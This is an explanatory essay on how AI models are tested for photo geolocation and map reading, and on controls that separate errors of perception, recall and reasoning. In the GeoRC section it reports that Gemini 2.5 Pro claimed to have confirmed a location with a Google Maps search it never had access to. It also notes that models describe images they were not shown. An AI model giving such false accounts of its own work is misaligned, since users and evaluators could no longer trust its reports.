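In October 2026, Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group that often has to work out where pictures were taken, tested Anthropic's claim. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) used 52 photographs that had never appeared online and were chosen to be harder than those in Bellingcat's earlier rounds. The test covered models from Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot AI, the commercial service GeoSeer, and GeoCLIP, an older system that doesn't generate text. Each had to return a single pair of coordinates. In separate preliminary tests, AI agents did better with geolocation skills and tools that Bellingcat is developing.

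Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best. Several models placed at least ten of the 52 photographs within 1 km, and the top ones placed more than half within 25 km. Postma and Ramalho conclude that models have improved greatly but that people are still needed, because no model was close to perfect at finding the exact spot.

These numbers largely agree with Anthropic's. Ten out of 52 is 19%, and with so few photographs the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 32%, which includes the 23.7% that Mythos Preview achieved. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as success. An answer that is 20 km off would beat most GeoGuessr players, but it is little use to an investigator who has to identify one particular building.

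The scoring rule matters for the same reason. Postma and Ramalho used the GeoGuessr score, which barely distinguishes an error of 500 metres from one of 5 km. They also used a logarithmic score from 0 to 100, on which reducing an error from 5 km to 500 metres adds as many points as reducing it from 500 km to 50 km.

The role of landmarks has changed quickly in Bellingcat's tests. In a 2023 test that the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) republished, Microsoft's Bing chatbot identified the city hall in Edmonton, Canada, only after testers told it the picture showed a building with a pyramid-shaped roof on a public square. GIJN concluded that Bing could identify very prominent landmarks that a person would find easily anyway. By mid-2025, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high was beating Google Lens, a standard tool for finding where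 a photograph was taken.

*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, also uses unpublished pictures, testing nine models on images that appear in no public dataset. This protects the test against models having seen the photographs in training. To measure how much models depend on a place's fame, a tester would also have to compare places that differ in fame.

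The Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) came close to doing so, on a very small scale. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) describes a test that the outlet's fact-checkers ran in November with ten photographs from colleagues' phones. Each came from a different country, and they ranged from city streets to open landscapes. Before the test, the fact-checkers ranked the photographs by how difficult they looked.

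They tested six systems once each, with the same prompt. Four were general chatbots: the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-6) and Gemini (running Gemini 3), ByteDance's Doubao, and DeepSeek with its search mode on. ChatGPT also searched the web. The other two were GeoSeer and Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool that combines a language model with reverse image search, satellite images and street views.

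ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and Geo-Sleuth 0.63 km, and both placed six of the ten photographs within 1 km. Gemini's median error was 259 km and DeepSeek's was 420 km. But GeoSeer earned the most GeoGuessr points in total, followed by Doubao. These two were less precise but more consistent across the ten photographs, and the points formula rewards avoiding huge misses.

The Paper warns that ten photographs and one run can't settle how good the models are. The median of ten errors is halfway between the fifth and sixth smallest, so a few photographs can change it greatly. DeepSeek placed five photographs within 25 km, so its median of 420 km means that its sixth-best answer was more than 800 km off, and neither of the two errors was close to 420 km. Two more bad misses could have moved ChatGPT's median from 390 metres to hundreds of kilometres. ChatGPT's apparent hundredfold lead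 over Mythos Preview is not meaningful, because Mythos Preview had no search and was tested on 6,000 other photographs.

The landmark result is equally fragile. The fact-checkers had ranked a street scene beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles as the easiest to locate, because it shows a well-known building and a legible bus stop sign, but it came only seventh by the systems' combined points. The systems did best on a photograph from Spain that the fact-checkers had ranked fifth easiest, and all six located it within 1 km. The Los Angeles photograph scored low mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. With six systems, one such miss removes about a sixth of the available points, so the low score reflects one model's mistake and is not evidence that landmarks are hard for AI.

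### Web search as another source of success

Search changes what a photograph test measures. A model without tools has to know what a place looks like, which favours famous places. If the model can search, a readable shop sign can be as useful as a landmark, even if the shop is obscure. In The Paper's test, DeepSeek searched for the text on a sign and then checked the map link on the shop's page. For a coastal photograph from Chile, ChatGPT noticed a pier and found a government decree that mentions a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Porvenir bay.

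EarthWhere is more informative because Qian and colleagues ran six models on the same images with and without search. On the country questions, search lowered accuracy by 1.72% on average, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.2%. Qian and colleagues suggest that the panoramas in these questions contain few details worth looking up. In one example, GPT-4o got the location right without search but overlooked the trees and fencing in the background when it could search.

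When models had to give a place name for a video frame, search raised their average score from 72.2 to 76.9 on YouTube frames and from 21.4 to 22.8 on Bilibili frames. In each group, four of the six models improved and two got worse.

In the results for exact coordinates, search apparently helped models find the exact spot once they had the right area, but didn't help them find the area. On the YouTube frames, all six models placed more photographs within 1 km when they could search, raising the average share from 47% to 57%. The average share within 200 km slipped from 81% to 79%. The most extreme case is OpenAI's o4-mini, whose share within 1 km rose from 27% to 53%, while its share within 200 km rose only from 69% to 71%. This pattern fits a warning from The Paper's fact-checkers that a model starting with the wrong candidate can easily go on collecting material to support it.

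Part of the gain may come from finding the answer instead of working it out. Every video frame comes from a public video that reveals the location, so a search for the right details could lead to the video or to a page that discusses it. Someone could check this by reading the search logs or running the same comparison on unpublished photographs.

The choice of videos has a much larger effect than search. Qian and colleagues calculate that, without search, models scored 42.7% higher on the YouTube frames than on the Bilibili ones. They attribute this to regional bias, because the YouTube videos mostly show Europe and America and the Bilibili videos mostly show China. Regional bias is probably part of the explanation, since text questions show similar regional gaps. But the two groups also come from different video makers, whose puzzles may differ greatly in difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed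 58% of the YouTube frames within 1 km and only 2% of the Bilibili ones, and how well the model knows each region is unlikely to explain a gap that large by itself.

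## Separating what a model sees from what it works out

A model can fail at more steps when answering a question about an image than one about a text. Before it can use a fact about a building in a photograph or on a map, it has to notice the building and identify it.

Suppose a model gets a map of central London that marks three museums with symbols and labels: the British Museum, the Imperial War Museum and Tate Modern. From these three options, the model must choose the museum south of the Thames that opened first. The map doesn't show opening dates. The right answer is the Imperial War Museum, which opened in 1920, while Tate Modern opened in 2000. The British Museum is older than both but is north of the river. A model could answer "Tate Modern" because of a mistake at any of five steps.

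| Step | How the model could arrive at "Tate Modern" |
|---|---|
| Detecting the evidence | It overlooks the Imperial War Museum's symbol near the edge of the map |
| Identifying it | It notices the symbol but misreads the label and takes the building for a war memorial |
| Recalling facts | It confuses the museum with its branch near Manchester, which opened in 2002 |
| Reasoning | The Thames runs roughly north for a stretch near the museum, and the model puts the museum on the wrong bank |
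| Answering | It settles on the Imperial War Museum but gives the letter for Tate Modern |

Detection and identification are both parts of perception. The options name all three museums, so a model that has read enough about London could also answer correctly without seeing the map.

### What CityBench can show

*CityBench* is the only example that Luo and colleagues cite for their complaint about "vision confusion". The benchmark has eight tasks in 13 cities. In the four tasks that use images, a model has to say where someone took a street-level photograph, estimate population density from a satellite image, list which of six kinds of infrastructure a satellite image shows, or follow written directions by looking at photographs along the way. In the other four, which use only text, it answers questions about a city's roads and places, predicts where a person will go next, finds its way to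 a destination street by street, or controls traffic lights.

The scores for the image tasks measure only outcomes, such as whether the model gets the city right or how often it reaches its destination. The models also answer these tasks without explaining themselves, so there is no written working to examine.

Some of the failures clearly come from the last step, giving the answer in the required form. GLM-4v-9B named the right city for 72.6% of the street photographs but scored 0.0% when asked for coordinates. InternVL2-8B scored 72.8% on coordinates, while the larger InternVL2-26B scored 0.3%. These models could probably still see the pictures when the required answer changed, and the benchmark's error analysis found that badly formatted answers were the most common mistake on image tasks.

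Yi-VL-6B's results are harder to interpret. It named none of the cities correctly, yet it came second of 16 models on infrastructure (81.6%) and tied for first on navigation (26.7%). Most satellite images presumably contain no airport, harbour or stadium, so a model could score well on infrastructure by rarely reporting any. Recall, the share of the infrastructure present that a model found, would show whether this happened, but the main results don't include it.

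The benchmark's builders compared three cities where models located photographs well (New York, London and Paris) with three where they did badly (Shanghai, Cape Town and Nairobi), and found far fewer Google and Wikipedia entries for the second group. A photograph of Nairobi is no harder to see than one of Paris, so this suggests the models lack knowledge of the second group. But the builders picked the six cities for their high or low scores and left out the other seven, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks.

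So Luo and colleagues are right that CityBench doesn't allow errors to be traced to perception or reasoning. They are less convincing when they blame the images, because CityBench's text tasks have the same problem. The best score on its text questions about roads and places was 39.8%, and readers can't tell from that score whether the errors came from missing facts or bad inference. Images add two more steps where a model can go wrong, which makes errors even harder to trace. Testers have at least four controls that can help.

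### Removing the image

The simplest control is to ask the same question without the image. If the model still answers correctly, it can do so from the wording, the options and its own knowledge.

*MapVerse* (Bhat, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this control for 11,837 human-written questions about 1,025 maps. The maps come from public websites, so models may have memorised some of them. One question shows a rainfall map of Vietnam and asks which capitals get less rain than the map's average. The answer is Nha Trang and Phan Rang-Tháp Chàm, but a model named Phan Thiet instead of Nha Trang. The model may have misread the map, or it may have answered from general knowledge of the climate, since Phan Thiet is also in a dry part of Vietnam. The second explanation would be much more likely if the model gave the same answer without the map.

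Models can answer a surprising share of the questions in some well-known image tests without seeing the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has university-level questions with images. It explains that the wording or options sometimes leave only one plausible answer, and that some questions ask about facts the model already knows. The museum question has the second problem.

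Templates create another shortcut. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained a text-only model on the questions and answers of two template-based tests of visual and spatial skills. The model's scores rose by 17.9 and 13.1 points without any images, so the answers evidently followed patterns it could learn from text. Many geographic benchmarks also use templates, and their builders should probably run the same check.

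*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six general and medical benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Models often described pictures they had not been given, sometimes including the number on a car's licence plate.

The 70–80% figure is the ratio of the two scores and does not correct for guessing. Suppose a model scores 80% with the images and 60% without them, so it keeps 75% of its accuracy. If each question has four options, guessing gives 25%, and the model keeps 35 of its 55 points above chance, or 64%. With two options, guessing gives 50%, and the model keeps only 10 of its 30 points above chance, or 33%.

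The result of the control also depends on how the tester words the prompt. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell markedly when they told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A tester who does this may underestimate how much a model can answer from the text alone.

A high blind score doesn't show that the model ignores the image when it has one. The model could know the answer to the museum question and still read the map. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, so it compares responses with and without the image as an indirect sign.

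Still, this control can show that models need the images to do well on a benchmark. *Toward AI-Friendly Cartography* (2026) tested two small models on maps that use shading to show values. With no image or a blank one, they scored about 27%, close to the 28% or so expected from guessing. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 34 and 61 points lower on the basic questions when the image was removed. That study didn't run the control on commercial models, which may know more and so score higher without the image.

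*HumanVQA* (2026) found that models scored between 57% and 94% with the image and between 49% and 60% without it. GPT-6-Luna's score fell from 88.4% to 54.3%, almost the same as the much older Qwen2.5-7B's score without the image (54.2%). Most of the differences between models on this test therefore seem to depend on the images, even though the scores without them are fairly high.

Removing other parts of the question can also help. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) runs each item in four versions: complete, without the image, without the question text, and with only the answer options. If a model picks the Imperial War Museum when it sees only the three names, something about the options gives away the answer.

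### Replacing the image with a correct description

A tester can also tell the model what the image shows, which removes the need for perception. If a model that failed the original question then answers correctly, it has the facts and can reason with them, so the failure probably came from perception.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, wrote 500 image questions, each with a text version that names the relevant thing in the picture. One picture includes a street sign for Peepee Falls, and the text version asks in which state one could find such a sign (Hawaii). They measure the cost of having to use the image as a relative drop:

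$$\text{RD} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{text}} - \text{score}_{\text{image}}}{\text{score}_{\text{text}}}$$

GPT-4o scored 77.6% on the text questions and 67.6% on the image questions, a relative drop of 12.9%. If the model answers an image question correctly only when it identifies the thing shown, and is equally likely to identify it whether or not it knows the answer, then it failed to identify what was shown in about 13% of the image questions.

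Refusals can distort the result. QVQ did better on the image questions (46.2%) than on the text ones (42.2%) because it refused 44.8% of the text questions. Wang and colleagues therefore gave no relative drop for QVQ, but they gave one for Llama 3.2 11B, which refused 26.0% of the text questions. The last column below recalculates the drop using only the questions each model attempted.

| Model | Text (%) | Image (%) | Relative drop (%) | Relative drop, attempted only (%) |
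|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 67.6 | 12.9 | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4 | 61.4 | 20.7 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.0 | 40.8 | 18.4 | 30.0 |

By the published measure, Llama loses less than Claude when it has to use the image, but on the questions they attempted, it loses nearly twice as much as Claude. The recalculated figures are imperfect because a model may attempt different questions in the two versions, but they make it hard to believe that Llama was better at interpreting the images.

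Maps pose a further problem, because describing one in words can give away what the model is supposed to work out. If the tester writes that the Imperial War Museum is south of the Thames, the model no longer has to work out which bank it is on. The tester could give the coordinates of the museums and the river instead, but then the model has to do geometry that somebody looking at the map would not need to do.

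### Asking what is shown

The tester can ask the model only to name what it sees. For the London map, the tester would ask which museums are marked. Asking "Is the Imperial War Museum on this map?" would be worse, because it tells the model what to look for and so makes the museum easier to detect.

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a whole benchmark built this way. Its 3,500 questions ask for the name of the thing in a picture, and none requires reading text, arithmetic or several steps of inference. About 15% of the questions show places and buildings. As of January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro got 47.4% of all the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 28.0%. Their scores on places and buildings were similar to these overall results, at 44.7 and 29.1 on a measure that combines accuracy with willingness to answer.

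These scores are low partly by design. Zhou and colleagues tested five leading models on all the candidate questions, then removed the questions that all five got right and some other easy ones. In the final set, 28% of the questions are ones that none of the five could answer.

Naming things also takes knowledge. A model that calls a Bichon Frise "a dog" gets no credit in WorldVQA, though it may have seen the dog clearly. Similarly, a model could describe an obscure church perfectly but be unable to name it because its training data never connected the name with a picture. Zhou and colleagues want to separate a model's "eyes" from its "brain", but a wrong name could come from a failure of either. *Worldwide LiveVQA* shows how much knowledge can matter. It scores recognition separately from multi-step reasoning, using material published between August and December 2025, and models without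 search did hardly better than chance. Many of the pictures were probably too new for the models to have learned what they showed.

It is best to ask the model for the name in a separate conversation, not in the same response as the answer, as Li and colleagues did. Even then, a correct name doesn't prove that the model used it to answer the original question.

### Supplying the facts

The last of these controls keeps the image and adds the facts the model would otherwise have to recall, as facts-supplied tests do for text questions. For the London map, the prompt would include the opening dates. A model that still fails has misread the map or the dates, or has reasoned badly.

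Giving dates for only the three marked museums would spoil the test, because the prompt would reveal which names are on the map. The tester could instead supply dates for 20 London museums, most of them not on the map, but the longer list gives the model more to misread and so introduces a small error.

The supplied material should also contain only the missing facts. The street map that Luo and colleagues added to their route test contained more than those facts, so the improvement was hard to explain.

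### Reading the controls together

Each control leaves some explanations open, but combining controls can narrow them down. This table gives invented scores for four imaginary models, as the percentage of correct answers to a set of open-ended map questions, where lucky guesses are rare.

| Model | Original question | No image | Correct description | Asked what is shown | Image plus facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
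| A | 50 | 5 | 90 | 55 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 52 | 95 | 90 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 52 | 95 | 52 |
| D | 50 | 48 | 90 | 95 | 50 |

All four models score 50% on the original questions. Model A has trouble with perception, since it does well when given a description of the map. Model B sees the map well but lacks facts. Model C sees the map well but gains almost nothing from either the description or the facts, so it probably reasons badly. Model D can see the map, has the facts and can reason, but it scores almost as well without the map, so it is apparently answering from the question alone.

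The scores for A, B and C come from adding perception to the formula for text questions. If $v$ is the chance that a model perceives the map correctly, and $k$ and $r$ are again its chances of knowing the facts and reasoning correctly, then

$$\text{original} = vkr, \qquad \text{description} = kr, \qquad \text{image plus facts} = vr$$

Dividing A's original score by its description score gives $50/90$, or about 0.56, which agrees with the 55% it gets when asked what is shown. Model D has the same ratio but names 95% of what is shown, which suggests that it can read the map but doesn't do so when answering the original questions.

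Real results would be less clear, because most models fail a little at every step and the steps aren't independent. A famous museum, for example, is easier both to recognise and to recall facts about. Comparing the versions question by question is therefore better than relying on averages.

### MapEval's three formats

*MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) presents map questions in three formats. In the text format, the model gets a written account of the relevant places, routes and travel times, taken from Google Maps. In the tool format, it has to request this information from a simulated map service. In the image format, it gets a picture of a map. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.3% with text, 64.0% with tools and 61.7% with images, so reading a map instead of text appears to lower its score by about five points.

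That comparison doesn't work because the questions differ. The text and tool formats share 300 questions, while the 400 image questions are a separate set that adds counting and leaves out trip planning.

| Question type | Claude, text (%) | Claude, tools (%) | Claude, images (%) | People, text (%) | People, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a place | 73.4 | 68.8 | 82.6 | 92.2 | 81.7 |
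| Nearby places | 73.5 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 90.4 | 82.4 |
| Routes | 75.8 | 65.2 | 45.0 | 81.8 | 85.2 |
| Trip planning | 49.3 | 71.6 | – | 88.1 | – |
| Counting | – | – | 47.7 | – | 78.4 |
| Unanswerable | 40.0 | 55.0 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

The problem remains even when we compare only questions of the same type. Among the questions about a place, for example, Claude had to give the direction of Victoria Falls from Harare in one text question, and say whether a tourist map of Rome marks a hospital with a star in one image question. Claude did better on the image questions about places, but they may be easier.

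The route questions are more suggestive because people did slightly better on them with images than with text, while Claude dropped from 75.8% to 45.0%. The image questions therefore can't just be harder for everyone. But this doesn't show that Claude misread the maps. In the text format, Google Maps has found the route and written the directions, so the model often only has to look up a step. With an image, it may have to find the route itself, which takes reasoning as well as perception. A fair comparison would need a map and a text with the same information for every question.

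Dihan and colleagues also report that accuracy on the image questions fell sharply on maps zoomed in beyond a certain level, which show more streets and symbols. This is consistent with models having trouble detecting or identifying things on the map, though people may also ask harder questions about detailed maps.

The text and tool formats are matched, so their scores are comparable. GPT-4o fell from 63.3% to 48.7% when it had to fetch the information itself, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 66.3% to 43.3%. These losses aren't all due to the models, because the program that manages a model's use of tools also affects its score. Dihan and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with two such programs, and it scored 27.3% with the standard one and 49.3% with the other, compared with 37.7% when given the information as text. The tool format also makes a model work in steps, which probably explains why Claude did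 so much better at trip planning with tools.

A smaller experiment separated arithmetic errors from other errors by giving models a calculator. On 47 text questions about straight-line distance, the calculator raised Claude's score from 51.1% to 85.1%. On 24 questions about compass directions, it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 29.2% to 91.7%. Most of the two models' errors on these questions therefore came from calculation.

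### Comparing the reasons as well as the answers

With all these controls, researchers infer the cause of an error from changes in the score. Another approach is to ask the model to explain its answer and check the explanation. *GeoRC* does this for photo geolocation. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 chains of reasons for 500 Street View scenes. All three covered the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. A typical reason is that short roadside posts with a reflector and a black cap occur in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries.

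A language model compares each candidate chain with an expert's. Precision is how well the candidate's statements match the expert's chain, and recall is how well the candidate covers the expert's statements. The final score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The benchmark also includes a baseline in which a language model receives the country and city but no image, and makes up reasons that sound plausible for that place.

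| Source of the reasons | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with each other | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0 to 97.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4 |
| Baseline with the location but no image | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |

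Large models came close to the experts at naming the country but were at least 13 points behind on the reasons they gave. The two abilities don't rise together, since GPT-4.1 had the best reasons and the worst location score of the five large models. Gemini 3 Pro's statements matched an expert's almost as well as another expert's did. It fell behind mainly on recall, leaving out much of what the experts mentioned. GeoRC's examples suggest that models often miss small details, such as the striped ends of a bridge in Panama or distant snow poles beside a Norwegian road.

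The four small open models scored between 22.4 and 29.1, not far above the baseline, and all had lower precision than it. GeoRC goes too far in concluding that some of them do about as well as if they had no image. The baseline is given the right location, which is a large advantage when inventing plausible reasons, while the small models had to work it out. They named the right country for 58–69% of the scenes, which they could hardly have done without getting some information from the images.

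The gap between the large models and the experts is also less certain than it looks. The experts scored only 56.7 points when compared with each other, because one may cite the road markings and another the soil. A model can therefore lose points for giving a good reason that the expert didn't mention. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have. The judge is given only text, so it can't check whether a feature is in the photograph. Its scores differed from people's by about 12 points on average on a sample that both graded. Many of those errors should cancel out over 800 chains, but a consistent bias towards the experts' style would not.

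Even a perfect explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. A model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before, and nothing forces those reasons to match the processing that led to the location. GeoRC found that models tended to jump to a conclusion and then list features that supported it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a scene in Ukraine and wrote that a search on Google Maps had confirmed the exact spot, although it had no access to Google Maps. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and without one.

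The experts' reasons have this weakness too, but to a lesser degree. A player who has seen thousands of Norwegian roads may recognise one at a glance and only then look for the snow poles.

A model's written reasons can still suggest what to test. Shown another scene, in Czechia, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered Germany and wrote that a white roadside post with an orange reflector was the standard German design. If that explanation is accurate, the model saw the post clearly but was wrong about where such posts occur, which would be an error of recall. A tester could check whether the post led to the answer by editing it out of the photograph, much as researchers mask landmarks, and asking again. If the model still answered Germany, something else in the picture was probably enough to produce the mistake.
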